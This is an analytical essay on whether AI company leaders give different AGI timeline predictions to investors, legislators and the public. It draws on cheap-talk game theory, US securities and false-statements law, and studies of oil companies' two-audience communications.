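# Testing whether AI executives' timeline claims shift with audience and timing

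## What would it mean for a timeline claim to shift, and what could explain it?

The people who run the leading AI companies often say in public when they expect AI to match or surpass humans. A timeline claim is a prediction that AI will reach a specific capability, called the milestone, by or around a given time. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, though companies define it differently. A claim's horizon is the time between the day someone makes it and the predicted date. Executives' horizons have mostly been short, and critics suspect that the dates help to sell something. One way to test this is to check whether the dates change with the audience (investors, legislators, employees, the public) or the timing (funding rounds, share sales, product launches). There appears to be no large systematic study of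 this, so most arguments rest on single quotations.

Many of those quotations come from four people. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Elon Musk, of Tesla and SpaceX, founded the AI company xAI.

Two of Altman's claims show the difficulty. In an interview that Bloomberg published on 5 January 2025, he said, "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term." He meant Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Days before the inauguration, Altman spoke to Trump by phone for 25 minutes. The Japan Times (2025), citing three people familiar with the call, reported that he told Trump the industry would achieve AGI during the Trump administration. According to the same account, he added that OpenAI, Oracle and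 SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres and reach AGI before Chinese competitors.

Altman may have expected AGI by early 2029 and told a journalist and a president so in the same month. But the date fell within the president's term and came attached to a deal, which gives readers a reason to distrust it. The columnist Parmy Olson distrusted the interview even before the call became public. Altman had admitted in it that his earlier date, 2025, was "totally random", and Olson argued in *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025), which NDTV carried, that such candour makes the next prediction sound more credible. Nothing in the reports of the interview or the call rules out either view.

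### The parts of a claim

A timeline claim has a speaker, a milestone, a date, a probability and a hedge. Headlines tend to include only the date, so readers can mistake a change in any of the other parts for a change of mind.

The milestone is the hardest part of a timeline claim to compare, because executives define it differently. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Hassabis set a higher bar at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He required all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the best scientists and artists, and put such a system five to ten years away. At the same meeting, Amodei predicted specific tasks: AI would do all the work of software developers within a year and "Nobel-level"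 research in several fields within two. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) presents this as a disagreement, and it partly is, since Hassabis also called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. But part of the gap between two years and ten exists because the two men are predicting different milestones.

Differently worded forecasts can give dates decades apart. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, expert forecasts for AGI have moved from mid-century toward the near term over five years. Yet experts in one survey still put the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the technology, at 2116.

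A later date can even be the bolder claim if the milestone is harder. In January 2025 Altman predicted AGI before January 2029. In September he gave 2030 as the date for "extraordinarily capable models", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) called this his boldest prediction yet about when AI will surpass human intelligence. Someone who recorded only the dates would conclude that he had moved his prediction back by a year or more. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*, Altman had told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and that some people would apply it to each of OpenAI's five levels of progress.

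The speaker credited with a claim can also change from a person to a company. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Fried's (2026) report is headlined *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, which names the company as the speaker. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

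A forecast's horizon can also change while its date stays the same, and the reverse. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a horizon of about seventeen years. If he repeated that forecast at the end of 2026, the horizon would be about two years, but the forecast itself would not have changed. When an executive says "a few years away" every year, the horizon stays the same and the predicted date moves later. Axios, in *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, points out that the phrase is convenient because it is near enough to tantalise people and far enough off that most will have forgotten the promise when it falls due.

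An executive can truthfully give different dates for the same milestone without changing their mind. Suppose, for illustration, that an executive privately thinks a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and a 90% chance by the end of 2040. They could truthfully say "it could come as early as 2026", "even odds by 2030" and "I'd be surprised if it took longer than 2040", giving dates up to fourteen years apart. Amodei's statements from early 2025 seem to fit this pattern. He told The Wall Street Journal that he was "relatively confident" that models would gradually get better than people at almost everything over the next two or three years. He has also said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". The first statement describes what he expects and the second what he considers possible, so he could hold both views at once.

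Hedges are the part of a timeline claim most easily lost in retelling. Some soften the claim ("I think", "probably"), while others set a condition, as when Hassabis said at Davos that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" first. In the opening pair, Altman's public claim has two softening words and the reported private claim has none. He may have spoken differently to Trump, but it is equally possible that the hedges were lost when three people told a reporter about the phone call.

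Some well-known reversals look weaker once the parts of the claim are separated. In early January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". On 20 January, amid rumours that the company had already built it, he posted that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) quotes the post, which also told followers to "chill and cut your expectations 100x". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Altman had "walked it back". Strictly, Altman had not, because OpenAI could know how to build AGI without having built it. But Altman's tone did reverse within two weeks, and tone is a large part of what listeners take away.

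Altman's timeline claims in the summer of 2026 similarly referred to two different milestones, AI capability in July and adoption in August. In July, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he told an investing podcast that AGI was very close. In August, he said on another podcast that everyone, himself included, had been too optimistic about timing. The fuller summary in 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026) shows that he meant how fast businesses and the economy adapt. He had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry in 2023, but customers kept using the same tools from the same companies.

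### Matched comparisons

A fair test has to hold most of these parts constant. A matched comparison is a pair of claims that one speaker makes about one milestone, close together in time, to different audiences. Keeping the speaker constant removes differences of temperament and employer, and keeping the milestone constant avoids differences in definition. The claims must be close in time because forecasters ought to update on new evidence, and in AI the evidence changes monthly. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis said five to ten years in January 2026 and two to three later the same year. Months of new results came out between those claims, and an honest forecaster could have changed their estimate that much in response.

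Altman gave the same date in his interview and his telephone call, which are about as close to a matched comparison as the public evidence usually allows. The agreement is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. A sincere speaker would give both listeners the same date, but so would a careful salesman who expected the call to leak or knew that Trump's staff could read Bloomberg. A mismatch would have been more informative, provided that someone had a transcript of the call.

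### Two hypotheses and the ground between them

According to the sincere-belief hypothesis, executives say what they expect, even if their expectation is biased. Its natural defenders are the executives themselves. Altman recalls that saying you would build AGI was "heretical" when OpenAI began, which is at least some evidence that he did not adopt the idea because it was fashionable with investors. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a general slowdown in AI development in September 2026. A defender can argue that executives who were only trying to sell their products would not want the whole industry to slow down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, called the worries "made up", but he has a commercial interest too, so his remark should be discounted as much as theirs.

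According to the strategic-messaging hypothesis, executives choose what to say for its effect on listeners, regardless of what they expect to happen. Hanna and Bender call AGI a "vague signifier" that lets "tech moguls make off with billions in capital investment", and say people define it in ways that suit their own economic arrangements. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He also answers the argument from warnings by saying that executives who call a technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate are making a sales pitch, because the claim leaves everyone else dependent on them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) states that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles, competitive pressures", and the need to stay ahead in the race.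 That claim about timing is testable, but the paper supports it here with a handful of predictions from different people in different years, which cannot connect any date to any funding round.

Between these positions lie several explanations that involve no lying and still give reason to discount the dates.

The simplest explanation is honest optimism. Founders of ambitious companies tend to overrate their chances. Altman wrote in 2019 that the most successful people he knew believed in themselves "almost to the point of delusion", a line that Quartz later applied to Altman's own record. Another explanation is self-deception, in which the incentive changes the belief itself. Someone whose company needs AGI to be near comes to believe that it is, and then sincerely says so. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) makes a related sociological argument. It compares an essay by Altman with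 one by Amodei, published within weeks of each other in late 2024, and finds the same rhetorical structure in both, although the two firms compete and have reason to sound different. Barkett grants that the essays can be read as rational signalling, meant to keep valuations up and regulators calm, but considers this reading incomplete because the firms' position also shapes what their leaders take their interests to be. Barkett chose these essays because both address the general public, which avoids the variation that would come from comparing a shareholder letter with congressional testimony, but a test for audience effects would need that variation.

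Selection can make timeline claims differ between industry and academia without any individual being biased. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI futures at Cambridge, suggested to AFP that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are "probably more likely to go and work at one of the companies" pursuing them. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) also cites a survey in which more than three quarters of respondents from a leading AI association thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Selection would produce such a gap even if everyone on both sides were candid. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman said that OpenAI's early recruiting pitch was "just come build AGI", and that it worked because "you filter out 99% of the world".

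Finally, a speaker may choose which of their sincere beliefs to stress. Olson noticed that Altman stressed the importance of safety in a blog post in January 2025, a month after telling a conference audience that AGI could arrive and "the world goes on mostly the same way." A person can believe both and still know which one a given audience would rather hear. This case is the hardest to classify because a speaker may sincerely believe every sentence and still be choosing strategically which ones to say.

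The well-informed insider, the optimist, the self-deceiver, the salesman, and the recruit who joined because he already believed that AI was close would all give a short timeline. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. If nine in ten sincere executives at these companies would name a date within five years, and nine in ten insincere ones would too, then hearing such a date doesn't change the odds that an executive is sincere.

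Matched comparisons are better at separating these explanations. Under honest optimism or selection, a speaker's F may be badly wrong, but it is the same for every audience. Under self-deception, F is also the same for every audience within any one week, but it might well shift toward earlier dates in the months before a funding round, so a cluster of early dates around such events would not by itself prove messaging. Selective emphasis produces different quotations that all fit a single curve, such as "as early as 2026" for one audience and "even odds by 2030" for another. A pair of claims that no single curve can fit would point to messaging, for instance if a speaker gave investors an 80% chance by 2028 and legislators a 20% chance by 2028 for the same milestone in the same week.

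### Sincerity, consistency and accuracy

People who argue about executives' timeline claims often confuse sincerity, consistency and accuracy. A claim is sincere if the stated probability matches what the speaker believes. A set of claims is consistent if one belief, updated as the speaker learned more, could have produced them all. Whether a forecast was accurate becomes clear when the predicted date arrives.

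Whether a claim is accurate, sincere or consistent are separate questions. Altman's expectation in 2023 that software businesses would change at once was, if he remembers it correctly, sincere but wrong. His "totally random" date of 2025 was hardly a forecast, but it would have been accurate if AGI had arrived that year. Musk said that self-driving taxis would be on the road by 2020. They were not, but we cannot tell from that alone whether he believed it. An executive who gives every audience the same inflated date is consistent but insincere, and one who revises the date after each new model may look erratic but be entirely honest. The missed deadlines that critics collect are therefore evidence about accuracy, and they bear on sincerity only if they are too regular for an honest person to have kept missing them.

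Accuracy is also hard to judge because people disagree about what would make a claim true. The deadline for Altman's claim about the president's term is January 2029. The claim has already come true by Brockman's standard, but it could still fail by the one Hassabis set at Davos, which requires the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

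## Why would an executive give different audiences different dates?

An executive has a motive to vary a date when audiences who believe it would respond differently. An investor who thinks AGI is close may buy shares in the executive's company, while a legislator who thinks so may try to regulate it. Anyone testing the strategic-messaging hypothesis therefore has to predict, before looking at the record, whether each audience will hear an earlier or a later date. Otherwise any difference between two dates would seem to confirm the hypothesis.

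### What "soon" is worth to the speaker

The motive is clearest with investors. AI companies spend heavily now in the hope of profits later, and the expected date of AGI affects what those profits are worth today. Suppose an investor wants a return of 25% a year and expects a stake to pay $100 once the company reaches AGI. The stake is worth about $51 today if AGI is three years away and about $11 if it is ten years away, even if nothing else about the company differs. A near date can also cause the speaker trouble later, because a company that raises money repeatedly must face investors again after the date has passed. The company therefore has some reason to prefer a date that falls after the next round or two.

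Telling politicians that AGI is near can help or hurt a company. A president who believes that AGI will arrive within the term, as Altman reportedly told Trump, has a reason to speed up permits and power lines. But a legislator who believes it also has a reason to demand safety tests or licences before then. A company that wants government help therefore has a reason to say "soon", while one that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to say "later". A company that expects to cope with strict rules better than its rivals might say "soon" and ask for the rules.

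The closest measurement of how companies address regulators concerns risk rather than dates. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) studied 348 submissions to the European Commission's 2020–21 consultation on AI regulation, each containing free text and survey answers. Business associations expressed more concern about AI risks in the text than in the survey, by an average of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 5. The gap was smaller or negative for public authorities. The paper suggests that a business may stress risk in public to present itself as the responsible leader of its industry, and gives Anthropic as an example.

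That result is consistent with strategic messaging but is only weak evidence of it. A language model scored the texts, and its scores for safety concern had almost no correlation with the survey answers (r = 0.029). The model rated how prominently a text discussed risk, while the survey measured how concerned respondents said they were. The texts and survey answers also came from the same consultation, so the gap may come from the format as much as from the audience. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina decline to treat the gap as a direct measure of strategic intent.

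Recruits are like investors, but they invest years of work instead of money. A student halfway through a doctorate has a good reason to leave for an AI company if AGI is three years away, and much less reason if it is twenty. Altman's early recruiting pitch, "just come build AGI", relied on that kind of appeal. Current employees are harder to impress because many use the models before release and can compare the claim with what they see. A near date may also frighten them. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical list of risk factors for an AI company's share sale, jokes that the company lets its staff scare the public on social media because the staff might otherwise leave.

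A near AGI date may lead customers to buy sooner if they fear that competitors will get powerful AI first. It may also lead them to wait, because a business that expects a far better model in two years has little reason to sign a five-year contract for today's. The seller's best message to customers may be that the current product is already worth having, which doesn't require an AGI date.

A near date makes the company seem important to the general public and its products seem worth trying. It also makes people worry about their jobs and safety, and legislators hear about those worries from voters. Investors, legislators, recruits and customers also follow the news, so an executive who names a date on television is speaking to all of them.

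### How much can an interested speaker tell one listener?

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct downside for the speaker, it does not bind the speaker, and it cannot be checked. Most timeline claims are close to cheap talk. Cheap talk can still inform people if the speaker and the listener want similar enough things.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a speaker who knows a number that the listener does not. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. They proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the speaker in effect reveals only which range the number falls in. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better the more closely the two sides' interests match.

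Suppose AGI is equally likely to be any number of years away from 0 to 20. The executive knows the true number but wants the investor to believe it is two years lower. Exact dates can't be credible in this situation, because if AGI is 14 years away, the executive will say 12. The investor will learn to add two years back, and the executive will then start subtracting four.

An investor can trust an executive who says only "soon", meaning under 14 years, or "later", meaning 14 to 20. An investor who hears "soon" estimates 7 years and one who hears "later" estimates 17, the midpoints of the two ranges. An executive whose true horizon is exactly 14 years wants the investor to believe 12. Both estimates are five years away from 12, so this executive has no preference between the messages. Executives with shorter horizons prefer to say "soon" and those with longer ones prefer "later", so both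 groups tell the truth.

Three ranges can remain credible if the executive wants to shorten the investor's estimate by only one year. At five years or more, none can, and the investor learns nothing from what the executive says.

The example suggests that a speaker with a stake in the date may be able to communicate only a broad range credibly, so a vague phrase like "a few years away" is not necessarily evasive. A precise date from someone with a large stake may contain no more information than the vague phrase does. In the example, "soon" also covers a much wider range than "later" because the executive's interest favors early dates.

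### Adding a second audience

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, added a second listener. Their speaker knows which of two situations is true and can talk to each listener privately or to both together. Each listener then chooses between two actions, and the speaker's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from those two choices.

Suppose AGI is either near or far, and an executive gives a timeline to an investor and to a legislator. If the investor believes AGI is near, the executive's payoff is +3 whether or not the belief is true, because the money arrives either way. If the legislator believes AGI is near, the payoff is +1 if the belief is true and −4 if it is false, because the legislator will eventually find out and hold it against the company. If either listener believes AGI is far, the payoff from that listener is 0.

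| Truth | Speaker's claim | From the investor | From the legislator | Total if both hear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | "Near" | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Near | "Far" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Far | "Near" | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| Far | "Far" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In private, the speaker gets 3 from the investor for saying "near" and 0 for saying "far", whether or not AGI is near. The speaker therefore always says "near", and the investor learns nothing from it. With the legislator, the speaker gains 1 by saying "near" when it is true and loses 4 by saying it when it is false, so the legislator hears the truth. In public, both listeners hear the same claim, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of the two. The speaker then does best by saying "near" when AGI is near (4 against 0) and "far" when it is far (0 against −1), so the investor hears the truth too. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

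Their general rule uses what the speaker gains, in each situation, when a listener believes the truth instead of the falsehood. With the investor, that gain is 3 if AGI is near and −3 if it is far. With the legislator, it is 1 if AGI is near and 4 if it is far. A speaker can be credible in private only if neither of that listener's numbers is negative, so the speaker fails this test with the investor and passes it with the legislator. For public talk, the same test applies to the sum of the two listeners' numbers in each situation. The sums are 4 and 1, so the speaker passes. A speaker with reason to be honest with each listener in private will therefore also be honest in public. The reverse does not hold, because a large positive number for one listener can outweigh a negative number for the other.

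Public talk tells listeners nothing if the legislator's punishment is too mild. If the −4 becomes −2 and nothing else changes, a speaker who publicly says "near" when AGI is far gains 3 from the investor and loses only 2 with the legislator, so the speaker says "near" every time. In a closed meeting, the legislator would still have heard the truth, because the false claim would lose the speaker 2 and gain nothing. The investor's presence spoils a conversation that would have been honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. So executives aren't necessarily more truthful in public than in private. In this example, they are more truthful in public only if misleading the legislator loses them more than the 3 they gain from the investor.

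The model assumes that the speaker knows the truth, whereas executives have only probabilities. Suppose the speaker assigns probability p to AGI being near, and listeners believe the claim. With the original payoffs, saying "near" to the legislator alone has an expected payoff of p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is positive only if p is above 80%. Saying it in public adds the investor's 3, for an expected payoff of 5p − 1, which is positive if p is above 20%. Saying it to the investor alone has a payoff of 3 whatever p is.

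An executive who thinks the chances are even would therefore say "near" to the investor and the public, and "far" to the legislator. Public discipline still deters a speaker who is nearly sure that AGI is far from saying "near", but it does little to deter one who is unsure, as most forecasters are. If the penalty is −2, a public claim of "near" is worth 1 + 3p, which is positive at any probability p.

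Critics often suspect executives of promising AGI to investors while reassuring legislators. That pattern requires the executive's payoffs to differ between the two audiences. Suppose that convincing an investor AGI is near is worth 3 to the executive if it's true and 1 if it's false, because a missed date hurts the next funding round. Convincing a legislator is worth −1 if it's true and −2 if it's false, because the executive doesn't want regulation, especially pointless regulation. In private, the executive always tells the investor "near" and the legislator "far", so neither learns anything. In public, both hear the same claim, and "near" is worth 2 if true and −1 if false, so the executive tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

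A speaker may also prefer to say nothing definite. Under the first set of payoffs, if both listeners initially think "near" has an even chance, that might be enough for the investor to buy but too little for the legislator to act. If the speaker stays vague, the investor behaves as if AGI were near and the legislator as if it were far, which is worth 3 to the speaker whichever is true. Telling the truth in public would be worth 4 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2. So before learning the truth, the speaker would prefer a setting where nobody expects a clear answer. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate the same motive with a boss who wants to keep both candidates for a single promotion, and so avoids telling either of them who will get it.

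There is some experimental support for the idea that a second listener changes what a speaker says. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov ran cheap-talk games in a laboratory and found that adding an audience changed what senders told the first one. Senders also passed on more information in the games where, in theory, honest communication is possible. However, the subjects knew the payoffs, whereas nobody outside an AI company knows how much its chief executive worries about disappointing a senator.

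The theory makes timeline claims hard to test. Private pitches matter most, because the speaker may have no reason to give anything but a near date, but outsiders see them least. Most available quotations come from public interviews, where executives may already give more similar dates because other audiences are listening. A study of interviews could therefore find no shift among executives who shift their dates freely in private. Private talk that is likely to leak, such as Altman's call with Trump, is more like public talk.

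A shift in executives' dates between audiences would not show that anyone had been fooled. An investor who knows that every founder gives a near date can ignore it and rely on other evidence. The founder still has to give one, because an investor who expects a near date would take a distant one as bad news.

### What a false date can cost in court

Legal penalties make some timeline claims riskier than others. The risk is low on a podcast, although US antifraud rules, chiefly Rule 10b-5, apply to misleading statements that affect people buying or selling shares, wherever the company makes them. It is hard to win such a case over a technology date, as Tesla's shareholders found when they sued over Musk's claims about self-driving cars, including when the technology would be ready. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), the trial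 judge found that most of the statements were too general, were not false when made, or fell under a legal safe harbour for forward-looking statements.

On appeal, the Ninth Circuit (2025) held that the investors had not adequately alleged that these "Timeline Statements" were false. It also refused to treat Musk's later statements about safety as proof that his earlier ones were false. Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports that the panel declined to reconsider. In this case, a missed deadline was weak evidence of insincerity in court too.

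The safe harbour in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if it attaches meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. It applies only to companies that already file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Tesla and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic did not qualify while they were private, so the same statement on a podcast could carry more legal risk for Altman or Amodei than for Hassabis.

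The antifraud rules still apply to a private pitch, but a private company can use an older, judge-made defence called "bespeaks caution". This defence generally requires enough cautionary language and no intent to deceive, according to the law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024). Private pitches probably carry little risk in practice, because few people hear them and an investor who complains publicly may reduce the value of its own stake.

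Lying to Congress can be a crime under the false-statements law, which, as amended in 1996, carries up to five years in prison. For statements to the legislature, the law covers administrative matters and any "investigation or review" under a committee's authority. A committee inquiry into an AI company fits that description better than a friendly hearing about the future of technology. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* covers both this law and the perjury laws, which can apply when a witness testifies under oath. A prosecutor would still have to show that the witness did not believe the date. James Coleman, who compared what oil companies told regulators and investors, writes in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Two Audiences, Two Stories* that "there is no penalty for deceiving regulators". That is too strong as a statement of law, since the false-statements law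 also covers federal agencies, but in practice predictions may usually go unpunished.

The prospectus, which a company files before first selling shares to the public, carries the most legal risk. The U.S. Code excludes from the safe harbour any forward-looking statement "made in connection with an initial public offering". Buyers can also sue over an untrue or misleading prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

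In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court explained how this applies to opinions. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had stated in its offering documents that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares argued that this made the stated belief untrue. The court disagreed, because an honest opinion that turns out to be wrong is not a false statement. But every statement of opinion also asserts that the speaker holds it, so the company can be liable if the speaker doesn't.

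This is close to the legal version of the sincere-belief test. The large exception is that, according to the Supreme Court, a company would not be liable for an opinion its executive disbelieved if it happened to be right. For example, an executive who invented an AGI date for a prospectus would escape liability if AGI arrived on that date.

A company can also be liable for a sincere opinion if it leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. Investors can expect an opinion in a prospectus to fit what the company knows, though they can't expect every known fact to support it. The Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful and does not mention that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior ones. That omission would not mislead investors, but hiding that its lawyers generally advised otherwise could. By analogy, an AI company would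 take a serious risk if it put a near date in its prospectus while its internal forecasts gave a much later one.

A precise opinion also suggests more investigation than a loose one, so a company's lawyers have good reason to replace "by 2028" with "in the coming years", or to remove the date. Sidley Austin's *CLL-16; IPO Modernization* (2026), a law firm's letter to the SEC, confirms that companies generally leave financial forecasts out of prospectuses and roadshows, the presentations they give to investors just before a sale. The same fear of liability applies to an AGI date, even though it isn't a financial forecast. If Anthropic's prospectus gave no date, for instance, we would learn little about whether Amodei believes the dates he gives elsewhere.

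The law also affects what executives say in the months before a listing. Gibson Dunn's *Communications during the IPO Process Best Practices and Pitfalls* (2025) advises companies not to discuss their growth and prospects during that period, and notes that the exception for routine factual news does not cover forecasts. Sidley Austin says companies often go quiet for longer than the rules require because they do not know exactly when they will file. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May 2026 that he would welcome changes to these rules, according to Insurance Journal (2026). While the rules remain, both hypotheses predict a drop in timeline claims before a share sale.

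### The direction each hypothesis predicts

Under the sincere-belief hypothesis, an executive should give every audience the same date, though the wording may differ because lawyers add hedges to a prospectus that nobody adds on a podcast. Under the strategic-messaging hypothesis, the date should shift in whichever direction helps the executive with that audience. With legislators, that direction depends on what the company was asking for, so a researcher has to establish the request before looking at the date. In the table, "nearer" and "later" are relative to the dates the same executive gives other audiences at about the same time.

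| Audience | What the speaker gains from "soon" | What the speaker risks | Sincere belief predicts | Strategic messaging predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors in a private pitch | Money at a higher valuation | Disappointment at a later round | Same date | Nearer |
| Investors reading a prospectus | Demand for the shares | Lawsuits without proof of intent | Same date with more hedges, or no date | Later or vaguer than in the pitch, or no date |
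| Legislators whom the company asks for help | Permits, power and public money | Lost trust if the date passes | Same date | Nearer |
| Legislators considering restrictions | Influence over the rules, if the company wants them | Tests, licences and delays | Same date | Later, unless the company wants the rules |
| Recruits | Applications from people with other options | Disappointed staff later | Same date | Nearer |
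| Current employees | Commitment, and more valuable shares | Disbelief, or resignations over safety | Same date | Nearer, but by less than for recruits |
| Customers | Earlier purchases | Customers who wait for a better model | Same date | No clear direction |
| The general public | Attention and new users | Fear, and pressure for regulation | Same date | No nearer than in private pitches |

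## How have researchers tested other statements for the same bias?

Researchers have looked for this kind of bias in industries that are far better documented than AI. Some compared what a company told two audiences, and others tracked what companies said shortly before they or their managers sold shares. A few studied AI forecasts directly and found little support for the best-known suspicion about them.

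### What oil companies told the regulator and the shareholders

The closest thing to a large set of matched comparisons comes from a dispute over ethanol. The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires oil companies to blend ethanol and other renewable fuels into the petrol and diesel they sell. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the required share each year after inviting comments on a draft. *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?* (Coleman, 2017) compares those comments with the annual reports (10-Ks) that the same companies filed for investors. An oil company has reason to tell the EPA that the rule will be ruinous and to tell investors that the company will cope, while an ethanol producer has reason to tell both audiences that the rule is good for business.

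Coleman found 36 public companies that commented on the EPA's annual rule between 2010 and 2013, of which 16 opposed it and 20 supported it. He paired each comment with the first 10-K the company filed after the EPA had settled that year's rule, which gave him 56 pairs and more than 10,000 pages. In each document, he counted the different ways the company predicted the rule would hurt or help it, such as by raising its production costs. He counted each prediction once per document, however often the company repeated it. One person coded everything, and two coders agreed 84% of the time on a sample of 48 passages.

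| Companies | What Coleman counted | Average in comments to the EPA | Average in 10-Ks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 opponents of the rule | Predicted harms to the company | 2.78 | 0.87 |
| 20 supporters of the rule | Predicted benefits to the company | 0.21 | 0.58 |

Thirteen of the 16 opponents told the EPA about more harms than they told their investors. A gap as large as the opponents' would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries. The supporters' gap is small, in the opposite direction, and of borderline statistical significance.

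Including the supporters makes Coleman's study much more persuasive. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina could not separate audience from format. Coleman could at least check whether comments to the EPA generally contain more predictions about the company than 10-Ks do, and ethanol companies' comments contained fewer. The check is incomplete because he compared benefits for one group and harms for the other. A comment period invites complaints, so any company might list more harms there than in an annual report, whatever it wanted investors to think.

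Company size could also be an innocent explanation. A 10-K need only cover risks that are likely to matter to the company as a whole. A fuel rule could cost a refinery a lot of money, but still too little for the oil major that owns it to mention to shareholders.

Shell is one of Coleman's starkest examples. Its American fuel business told the EPA to lower the targets to avoid "severe economic harm", while its parent company told investors only that such rules were helping the market for biofuels, of which it was a large producer. Strictly speaking, though, the subsidiary and its parent are different speakers. *More Walk, Less Talk*, a published response to Coleman, blames gaps like this on the complexity of large organisations more than on duplicity, and Coleman himself notes that different lawyers may draft the two documents. Another response, *Puffery or Promises*, accepts that the companies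 told the two audiences different things, but objects that counting positive and negative statements cannot show that any particular one was false.

The count also cannot show which audience heard the distorted version. Coleman acknowledges in his summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog that investors may have received a fair assessment and only the EPA an exaggerated one.

One older example avoids the problem of comparing different speakers. In 1970 Lee Iacocca, then president of Ford, warned that the bill that became the Clean Air Act "could prevent continued production of automobiles." Ford's annual report for that year, which Iacocca and Henry Ford II signed, expressed "no doubt that our industry will continue to grow". The two statements leave opposite impressions, but Coleman points out that they don't contradict each other. Iacocca may have thought that the law could shut down car production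 but that warnings like his would get it softened. Regulators did later delay some of the standards. Coleman thinks speakers with two audiences are usually too careful to contradict themselves, and instead rely on emphasis, omission and vagueness.

If AI executives are equally careful, their statements to different audiences would differ in which milestone they chose, what conditions they attached, and whether they gave a date at all. They would be unlikely to promise AGI by 2028 to investors and by 2040 to a Senate committee. A researcher would therefore have to code all of these differences, including cases where the executive gave no date. The "different lawyers" explanation would matter much more in comparing a chief executive's podcast interview with a policy team's written submission than in comparing the same person's statements to both audiences.

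Coleman's control group, the ethanol companies, is also worth copying. They had reason to praise the fuel standard to everyone, just as an AI company that wants strict rules has reason to give short timelines to both legislators and investors. If its executives gave the two audiences different dates anyway, the setting would be a better explanation than the incentive.

### ExxonMobil's files and its advertisements

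Coleman had only public documents, but research on ExxonMobil also used the company's internal files, which are better evidence of what a company believed. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 documents: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and pamphlets, and 36 "advertorials" (advertisements written like opinion pieces) in The New York Times.

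Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes recorded whether each ExxonMobil document they studied acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused, expressed doubt about it, did both, or took no position. One of them coded all the documents. Both then coded 36 of them independently and agreed on the overall position in 89% of cases. Among documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. None of the advertorials mentioned the risk that fossil fuel assets would lose their value, which 24 of the other documents discussed.

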